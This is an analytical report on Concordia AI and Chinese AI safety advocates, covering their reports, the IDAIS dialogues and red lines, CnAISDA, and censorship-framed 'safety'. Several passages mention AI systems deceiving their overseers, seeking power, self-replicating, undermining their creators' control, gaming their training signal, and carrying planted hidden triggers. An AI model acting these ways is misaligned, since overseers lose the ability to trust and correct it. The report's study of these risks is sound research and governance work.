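# Concordia AI and Chinese AI safety researchers on the value of international engagement

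## Who the Chinese advocates of engagement are

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and several senior Chinese scientists argue that China and other countries should work together on the risks of advanced AI. The scientists include Andrew Yao, who holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Zeng Yi, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. They worry about risks ranging from terrorists using AI to develop weapons to people losing control of AI systems. They favour more international engagement, which here means contact between Chinese and foreign people or organisations on AI risk through reports, dialogues, joint research, summits and official talks.

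Their case contradicts common American assumptions about China. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview with Concordia's founder on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host recalled policy conversations in Berkeley, some of them with technical staff at leading AI developers. Many people there assumed that China will never slow its AI development, and some assumed that it does not care about safety. Contact with Chinese researchers has much more to offer if these assumptions are wrong, because it could then correct a serious mistake.

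### Terms

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), one of Concordia's reports for foreign readers, uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes lethal autonomous weapons, so the cooperation it considers is civilian.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both AI safety, which means preventing harm from accidents and misuse, and AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack. Where the meaning is unclear, Zhou, Ng and Tse translate it as "safety/security".

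Chinese officials often use *anquan* to cover control of content as well. China's first national standard on the security of generative AI, from February 2024, lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but contains no concrete measures against them. Its numerical tests concern content. A developer must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% must pass. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) found that a government think tank's testing platform likewise scores models on gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the country's technical standards for generative AI. The official agenda has also widened. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia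 AI's English-language newsletter, covered a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and about AI combined with biology. A Chinese official who promises more *anquan* may therefore mean protection against catastrophe, tighter censorship, or some of each, and only the details of the measure will show which.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks that mix officials with private experts Track 1.5, and talks among private experts only Track 2. The Chinese and US governments set a first meeting on AI for May 2024 in Geneva, and launched a new AI dialogue in May 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and foreign scientists draw up joint statements, are Track 2. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, of which only two concentrated on frontier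 AI safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from industry.

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests or coordinates work on AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Ten jurisdictions had one by February 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The British and American institutes test models themselves, while Canada, France and India divide the work among existing organisations. China did the same with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that mainly represented the country abroad, at least in its first months.

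### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia, studied at Harvard, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Hong Kong, and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. The profile calls his company by an earlier name, Concordia Consulting. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference, says he also worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release its early language models, then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, develop ethical principles. He started Concordia at about that time to connect the Chinese and Western AI communities he had worked with.

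Concordia is a certified social enterprise, a business with a social mission, and in 2024 it described itself as the only one in China devoted to AI safety and governance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the same podcast host's account of two weeks in the country in July 2026, makes that claim more plausible. He found no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector in AI safety, where a few people with an unpopular idea and one wealthy patron can work for a decade. In China, academics on ordinary career tracks do the comparable work at universities.

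Concordia works in three areas, the first of which is advising on Chinese governance. It is deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body that four central government departments oversee. Tse says it also takes part in national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies.

Concordia also tries to build up technical safety research inside China. Early on it ran a lecture series on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A staff member called the series China's first on the subject in the forum post *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*. The speakers were Western researchers such as Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark, and Concordia translated English papers to publicise the series. It later organised a fellowship. By 2025 Tse was describing this work as direct collaboration with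 AI companies and laboratories, including a framework for managing severe risks that Concordia wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia seems to have shifted its emphasis from getting students interested in the subject to changing what developers do.

The remaining area is international cooperation. Staff attend the global AI summits, publish in English on Chinese policy and research, and bring foreigners to China. In July 2024 Concordia AI hosted a forum in Shanghai where Zhang and Zeng spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a multi-country review of the evidence on AI risks. Kwan Yee Ng, a manager at Concordia, has helped write that review, and her work at Concordia includes its dealings with the United Nations and its Track 2 dialogues, according to her Oxford profile, AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

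In a 2024 disclosure, Concordia said that it is independent and that no government or political group funds it. It also said that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and that none of these dealings related to the report containing the disclosure. It did not name the companies or say how much they paid.

This is a conflict of interest, since Concordia assesses the safety practices of Chinese companies. The 2024 report still contains findings unfavourable to those companies. Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded that three laboratories with new models had apparently done little about frontier risks. They also said it was difficult to verify a claim by Ant Group, a financial technology company, that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics. Access may be a stronger pressure than fees, because an organisation that advises Chinese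 officials has reasons to be careful about how it describes them. A financial disclosure would not reveal this pressure.

### The scientists and policy figures

Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. At Tsinghua he leads the College of AI and an institute whose undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, supplies graduates to some of the country's leading AI start-ups. President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter to him. Yao is a main convener of IDAIS and has also spoken bluntly in China about the danger of AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

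Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before becoming a dean at Tsinghua, and he helped convene the first IDAIS meetings. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* lists him and Yao among its senior advisers. Like several other Chinese technology leaders, he has said that AI companies should reserve a minimum share of their staff or funding for safety.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He holds the most formal positions of the three. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works much like a safety institute for the city. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American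 nonprofit, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks.

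Zeng and Xue have official advisory roles. Fu's authority comes from an office she used to hold. Singer and colleagues profile Yao at some length but mention no government committee. He has scientific prestige and a letter from Xi, which shows favour but doesn't guarantee that anyone takes his policy advice. Zhang's known positions are in business, at the university and on international panels. Tse has no government post, but his organisation advises government officials.

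Chinese academics can influence policy without holding government office. Singer and colleagues explain that they are among the main channels for policy ideas and often advise senior leaders. Their closeness to the government also limits their independence. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. None of these advocates can commit the Chinese government to anything.

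### Three claims about engagement

"Engagement is valuable" can mean that it informs foreigners about China, changes opinion and institutions inside China, or leads to joint work that lowers risk. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that engagement informs foreigners is the easiest to check. People and organisations based outside mainland China and without an official role there can compare what Concordia publishes with the laws, papers and speeches it cites. They can then look for a government, company or researcher that changed a judgment as a result. Readership is weaker evidence. Concordia's newsletter had more than 700 subscribers in 2024, from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the press, so it reached relevant people, but this does not show whether any of them did anything differently.

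The claim about change inside China needs more support than a sequence of dates, because foreign contact and domestic concern grew together. Singer and colleagues trace worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, well before the Bletchley summit, and the science ministry's call for human control also came before the summit. Better evidence would be Chinese documents that adopt a foreign model, testimony from those who pushed for it, and some reason to think that domestic causes alone would not have produced the same result. Singer and colleagues come closest to providing such evidence, with dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

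The claim that joint work lowers risk is the hardest to support. The joint work clearly exists. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were lead writers of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, for a steering committee that included Tse, Xue, Yao and Zhang together with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. But such work lowers risk only if developers then build, test or guard their systems differently. Evidence of that would be companies adopting a shared test or standard, followed by a measurable drop in dangerous behaviour. Promises are weaker evidence. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit never published the risk frameworks they had promised.

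### Reading what the advocates say

Much of what these people say in English is meant for foreigners. Concordia's newsletter explains China to readers abroad, and Tse's article in *Time* magazine was titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Writing for foreigners affects what they choose to stress, though it does not make the content false. Statements to Chinese audiences deserve more weight, particularly where the speaker has something to lose. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once lectured Xi and other leaders on AI, wrote of the possible "extinction of humanity" in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. What he wrote there is better evidence of what people can argue inside the system than a similar statement at a summit in Europe would be.

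The advocates also gain from the contact they recommend. Singer and colleagues call them policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their time and reputation in getting an idea adopted, and argue that CnAISDA's launch raised the political capital of its member institutions and experts. International cooperation is also one of Concordia's lines of business. The advocates would therefore probably rate engagement highly even if it achieved only a little.

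Some of their views have to be inferred from what they signed or helped to organise, and joint texts are compromises. Participants in the first two IDAIS meetings, which Zhang helped to convene, called for at least one third of AI research and development funding to go to safety and governance. But when Zhang and two other Chinese technology leaders gave their own figures for companies, they were between 10% and 20%.

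## Concordia AI's reports and its case for understanding China

In a 2024 podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, Brian Tse explained why Concordia writes for foreigners. He said that Chinese experts follow Western work on AI safety every day, including the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's research on controlling very capable models, but that their foreign counterparts often know very little about similar work in China. A year later, in a *Time* article titled *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse argued that many Americans in policy and technology believe China doesn't care about AI safety, and that this belief helps justify a reckless race.

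The evidence that foreigners know too little about Chinese work is fairly good. The evidence that their ignorance leads to racing is much weaker.

### From ignorance to racing

Chinese documents support Tse's claim that experts in China follow foreign work. A Tencent report from the winter of 2023–24 had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values and noted how much OpenAI was spending on the problem. In April 2024, Baidu's security team wrote about tests of GPT-4 for disinformation and biological misuse. Both examples come from the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, but anyone who reads Chinese can check the originals.

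Tse said that Concordia's first report, in October 2023, was the first attempt it knew of to map China's whole AI safety field in English. The China AI Bulletin, a separate newsletter, also says that people discussing international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of China. Both publications exist to fill this gap in foreign knowledge, so they have a reason to exaggerate it, but the assumptions that The Cognitive Revolution's host encountered in Berkeley suggest that it is real.

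Ignorance only partly explains the belief that China is indifferent to AI safety. Better information would give foreigners a more accurate view of China, but some of what they learned would be discouraging. Lily Kuo's Straits Times article *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes AI doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible.

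The weakest part of the argument is the claim that beliefs about China cause racing. If American politicians use China as a pretext, they have other motives for racing, and those motives will remain when the pretext is gone. A government may also race against a rival it considers careful, because it fears what that rival would do with a lead.

Events in September 2026 support this doubt. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, described the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington that month. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China took the same position. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering", so Americans who want to race could cite something China's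 government had actually said.

People can care about safety without being willing to slow down. For example, Tse quotes a remark made at Davos in January 2025 by Ding Xuexiang, whom Tse calls China's top technology official. Ding recommended safety as a way to go faster, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

Tse is more persuasive on the narrower question of whether rules would make the United States fall behind, as opponents of regulation in Washington say. China already has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it remains the main competitor they worry about. Thorbecke (2026) made a similar case for Bloomberg Opinion in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, arguing that American lawmakers can no longer convincingly use China as an excuse for inaction. Accurate information about China can weaken that excuse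 even if it does nothing to end the race.

### The case for including China

Concordia first used this argument in the British debate over whether to invite China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. That summer it argued publicly that the summit was a rare chance to bring the major powers together on risks that no country could manage alone. It thought the summit should first address the dangers of frontier models and agree on a shared statement about them. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, Britain, the EU and more than 25 other countries.

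The declaration proved Concordia right that China would sign such a text. It doesn't show that Concordia's arguments won China the invitation, and the first report came out in October, after the summer's debate. (What the summit did inside China is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

Kwan Yee Ng told the Carnegie Council that excluding China can also lead to parallel governance efforts, which make it harder to coordinate joint work on safety. She pointed to the AI study group set up by the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

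The Initiative doesn't fit Ng's warning well. Xi announced it in October 2023, weeks before Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. China seems to want its own forums, centred on the UN and developing countries, whether or not Western governments invite it to theirs. Ng acknowledged that parallel efforts need not conflict. Her warning is more convincing as a claim that excluding China gives outsiders fewer chances to keep the separate efforts compatible.

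Tse also compares the situation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties and worked together to eradicate smallpox. These examples show that rivals can cooperate, but both had advantages that AI may lack. Each side could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, and neither gave up any military advantage by vaccinating people. A government that holds back a powerful AI model may give up a great deal, and its rival would struggle to confirm that it was holding the model back. The treaties support Tse's emphasis on information, since each side needed to know what the other was doing before it could agree to limits.

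### How Concordia compiled the reports

Tse expected the October 2023 report to run to about 50 pages, but it came to more than 150. Concordia wrote it mainly in English for foreigners, with an accompanying article in Chinese. Concordia also consulted experts in China to check that the account was complete and matched their own understanding. This probably removed mistakes, but it also let people with a stake in the account comment on it before foreigners saw it.

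The first two editions cover the same six areas: technical safety research, international governance, domestic governance, lab and company practices, expert views, and public opinion. Most of the evidence is laws, speeches, company documents and polls. For technical research, Concordia built a database and published it with its methods, so this is the easiest part for an outsider to check.

The database behind the May 2024 edition covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only work on frontier AI, which in practice means large models or AI for scientific research. Concordia sorted the papers into alignment, robustness against attacks and unexpected inputs, "systemic safety" (wider dangers such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse), and monitoring. Monitoring includes interpretability, the study of what happens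 inside a model, and tests for dangerous abilities.

The report counts only papers on frontier models, which makes the list cleaner but leaves out many relevant papers on smaller ones. Interpretability is undercounted the most, since much of that work uses small models. The report's finding that Chinese researchers do little interpretability work is therefore partly a result of this restriction.

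Concordia identified the leading groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, where the people who guided the work usually appear. A group qualified if one of its researchers appeared there on at least three frontier safety papers.

Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on the 2023 report, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It still gives briefings. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. In listing its briefings, Concordia does not identify any decision that changed as a result.

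### What the 2024 edition found

Chinese researchers published nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the May 2024 report, up from an average of 6 a month in the seven months before that. They published roughly 130 papers over the 13 months, and alignment was the most common subject.

Some of this work directly addressed severe risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released a test with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. A group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and for cooperation with other AI systems. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in AI agents and had substantial success making shopping agents misbehave.

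Concordia identified 11 key groups, down from 13 in 2023 because it had raised the bar for inclusion. It used "Chinese" broadly, since one of the 11 belongs to Microsoft and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Zhou, Ng and Tse also argued that the research was likely to be good, because 8 of the 11 groups had a leading member with a conference award, an award nomination or a high citation ranking. Those honours mostly reflect earlier work, often on other subjects, and Concordia called the measures incomplete and lagging.

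The findings on companies were much less encouraging. The Shanghai AI Laboratory said it had a new way to stop a model from gaming its training signal, but did not explain how it measured success. Zhipu AI, a leading start-up, defined safety mainly in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial content. Its chief scientist said he was working on the alignment of very advanced AI, but the company had published no papers on it. DeepSeek called alignment with human values its ultimate aim, but reported no safety test results in its technical paper for a new model.

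National leaders showed little interest in frontier risks either. The government's main annual policy document for 2024 announced a programme to spread AI through the economy and did not mention general or large-scale AI models. When Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of AI, the public material mentioned safety only briefly, on a presentation slide. The science minister wrote that "development is the greatest security". In the six months the report covered, the government issued no new binding rules on frontier AI. A state science foundation did invite its first projects on aligning AI with human values, but the programme was worth about $400,000 in total and safety was only part of it.

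Concordia found only one new opinion poll, and it was poor. *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet, reported that 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The pollsters did not make clear what "loss of control" meant or ask how people weighed the danger against the benefits. Neither Concordia nor its critics can say much about what the Chinese public thinks.

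### What changed by 2026

Concordia published further editions in 2025 and in July 2026. In his *Time* article, Tse wrote that China's output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the newest edition's figures of 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia now counts 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

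April's total was almost four times the monthly average in the 2024 edition, but it is a single month, and papers tend to cluster around conference deadlines. If the threshold for counting a group stayed at three papers, the number of groups would also rise with the number of papers, even if safety's share of Chinese AI research did not grow. Still, the growth is too large for these effects to explain all of it.

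The Chinese government's attention to AI safety has also grown. Tse's article reported that Xi chaired a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks, and that China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse added that regulators had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products, and that China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. These figures are harder to interpret, since regulators can remove products and write standards for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

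Companies have begun to act on safety, at least on paper, whereas Concordia AI found almost no such steps to report in 2024. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments for AI agents in February 2026. That autumn Concordia AI covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the use of the Kimi models for cyberattacks.

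### The risk monitoring platform

Concordia now also tests models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives Chinese and foreign models a "Risk Index" in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. This fills a gap in the earlier reports, which depended on what developers chose to disclose.

The results have been worrying. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes an early round of tests, found that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early, then fell in areas including cyberattacks.

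In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and by August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from the new version's methods, so it would be unwise to add it to the earlier percentages. But both sets of figures moved in the same direction, despite a rising number of safety papers.

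### Papers and company practice

A university can publish many papers on dangerous AI while the companies that build the strongest models ignore them. The best evidence of this gap is a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and just nine had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

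Companies may have tested more models in private. The total also covers releases since 2021 and, at nearly 100 per company, must include many minor ones, so 3.6% probably understates what companies disclose about their best current models. Even so, nine results by launch day is very few, and it fits what Concordia found in 2024.

Company promises have not closed the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025. It also says compliance with the 2024 Seoul commitments has been patchy worldwide, so the Chinese signatories' failure to keep theirs is an extreme case of a common problem.

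Companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, calls inadequate safety a global problem. Mistral, the leading European company, came last even though the EU is a leader in regulation. This supports Tse against anyone who singles out China, but it also weakens part of his case, because it shows that a government's rules can be a poor guide to what its companies do.

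### Political control as safety

In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, disagreed with some Western researchers who had begun to argue that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. He said the Chinese authorities put the party's political security first.

Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed Chinese safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

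Colville also tested Chinese chatbots. The China Media Project asked three of them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's cultural policy instead. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted government initiatives.

This criticism seriously weakens part of the evidence in *Time*. The safety assessments that Chinese regulators require before a chatbot's release are largely the kind that Colville describes, so a foreigner can learn little from them about how China handles catastrophic risk. The criticism does not apply to the research on biological misuse or loss of control, and Colville accepts that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic dangers.

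Tse had offered a partial reply in the 2024 podcast. He conceded that much of the early regulation was about content, but said regulators could easily add other dangers, such as help with making harmful chemicals, to the registry and assessments they already run. This is plausible, since the legal framework exists and companies are used to it. But the same framework makes censorship more effective, and Colville counts a state's power to shape public opinion through AI as a catastrophic risk.

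### Concordia's interest in good news

Besides its consulting fees and official access, Concordia has another reason to prefer good news, because its argument for cooperation is stronger if China looks serious about safety. Its best defence is that it also publishes bad news, which an organisation that only wanted to reassure foreigners would leave out. For example, *AI Safety in China #24* told foreign readers that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same issue reported the think tank's finding that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

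The bias is easier to see in what Concordia puts first. The executive summary of the 2024 report opens with the growth in safety research and mentions China's signature at Bletchley. It says that industry associations focus mainly on content and data security, but it leaves out how little the three developers disclosed and the poor quality of the polls. An official who read only the two summary slides would have come away with a more hopeful picture than the other 105 slides support.

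## How foreign contact shaped Chinese statements and institutions

Foreign contact probably influenced the form of China's AI safety institutions more than their power. Chinese scientists who had attended international meetings set up CnAISDA as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. A Chinese industry body wrote its own version of the safety promises that companies made at the Seoul summit. There is little evidence that either step has made AI models safer, and the government had diplomatic reasons of its own for backing CnAISDA.

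### What the scientists said and signed

Soon after signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk, Zeng Yi addressed the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. He warned that people "have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, he also proposed a Security Council working group on AI and said humans must keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

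China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting. He too wanted people to be able to stop an AI system at critical moments, but he also accused a "certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Chinese officials often criticise American policy when they call for cooperation. Concordia's summary of Zeng's speech includes no such criticism.

At a Beijing conference in June 2023, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell discussed how to achieve international cooperation before countries began an arms race over AI that matches human abilities. In May 2024, *Science* published an article that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan wrote with others. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* announced the article, which warned of large-scale misuse and "an irreversible loss of human control". In a Shanghai speech two months later, Yao compared AI to a new species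 and said that destruction could come either from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

Since then Yao has talked more about how to cooperate. In Paris in February 2025 he proposed sending students and scholars from developing countries to technologically advanced ones. In July 2026 he told a closed meeting in Shanghai that no country can make AI safe alone, and that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. His remarks were partly diplomacy, since foreign officials attended, but they were also specific enough for foreign researchers to check by seeing whether Tsinghua publishes tests they can run.

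Zeng also sat on the expert panel for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhang was a senior adviser to it. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to both that edition and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The dialogues and the red lines

Yao, Zhang, Russell and Yoshua Bengio convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the meeting's full statement. The signatories, who included Zeng, wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also called for a global network of AI safety institutions before any country had announced an AI safety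 institute.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
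- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The other four lines depend on the one on deception, since tests are of little use if a model can fool the people running them. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to interpretation. The signatories wanted researchers to turn the lines into tests before any model came close to crossing them, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. They also proposed giving access to global markets only to countries whose AI rules passed an international audit. Agreeing to this would be a large concession for any major power, including China.

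The Oxford and Beijing statements both call for a third of AI research money to go to safety. Zhang signed both, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but in his own name he has backed a lower share for companies. The joint figure may be what the scientists think the problem requires, and the lower one what they think a company might accept. The lower figure is the better guide to what Chinese companies will do.

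IDAIS has met three more times. At the Venice meeting in September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on checking safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants said that some AI systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, Brian Tse and a co-founder of the Chinese AI start-up StepFun signed the Shanghai statement.

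Yao and Zhang both signed the latest statement, from London in 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories predicted non-state groups with little technical skill would gain, within a year, some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have had. They asked governments to treat such attacks, and the biological misuse of AI, as a common threat. Rival governments can accept this more easily than the Beijing proposals, because they can protect themselves against criminals and terrorists without limiting their own most advanced models.

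At least a few people in China's policy system have read these statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes journal commentaries on a government-backed AI safety framework. A state cybersecurity body oversees the journal. In these commentaries, experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted the Venice statement when discussing catastrophic risks.

### From Bletchley to Paris

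Singer and colleagues argue that the British and American AI safety institutes announced at Bletchley gave some leading Chinese experts a reason to want a Chinese one.

The idea became public in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised it on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. Several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The party's decision mentioned this alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. But the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", so the leadership may not have been thinking about loss of control.

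Several groups then competed to become China's national institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a national one. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide of a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led Beijing's municipal institute.

DigiChina, a Stanford University project, notes in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not join the countries that promised to build a network of AI safety institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, China was not among its ten members, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. It is unclear whether the organisers excluded China or China had no institute to send.

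CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. The Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not members. Zeng's own institute lost the contest, but he still has a place in the network because he works at the Institute of Automation and CnAISDA's website lists him among its experts.

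The most surprising member is CCID, which mainly supports industrial development and had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the government may have wanted it there to balance the members who care most about safety.

### The founding initiative and Fu Ying's case

CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative in Paris. It proposed:

- a global framework for AI safety centred on the UN, in which national safety institutes also play a part
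- joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime, and against disinformation
- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early warnings for systems that could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence
- more sharing of information about standards, regulation and research
- international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks
- help for developing countries with infrastructure and safety testing.

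Some of this seems to come directly from IDAIS. The Beijing statement said governments should have visibility into the most advanced AI and ways to stem the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". CnAISDA's first point is likewise that the world should track the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The Chinese version is even closer, because it uses the ordinary word for "distribution". Yao convened IDAIS and spoke at CnAISDA's launch, so the wording could easily have passed through him.

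CnAISDA's founders left out the most demanding proposals, including compulsory registration of models and the link between safety rules and market access. They encouraged countries to spend more on safety research but gave no figure.

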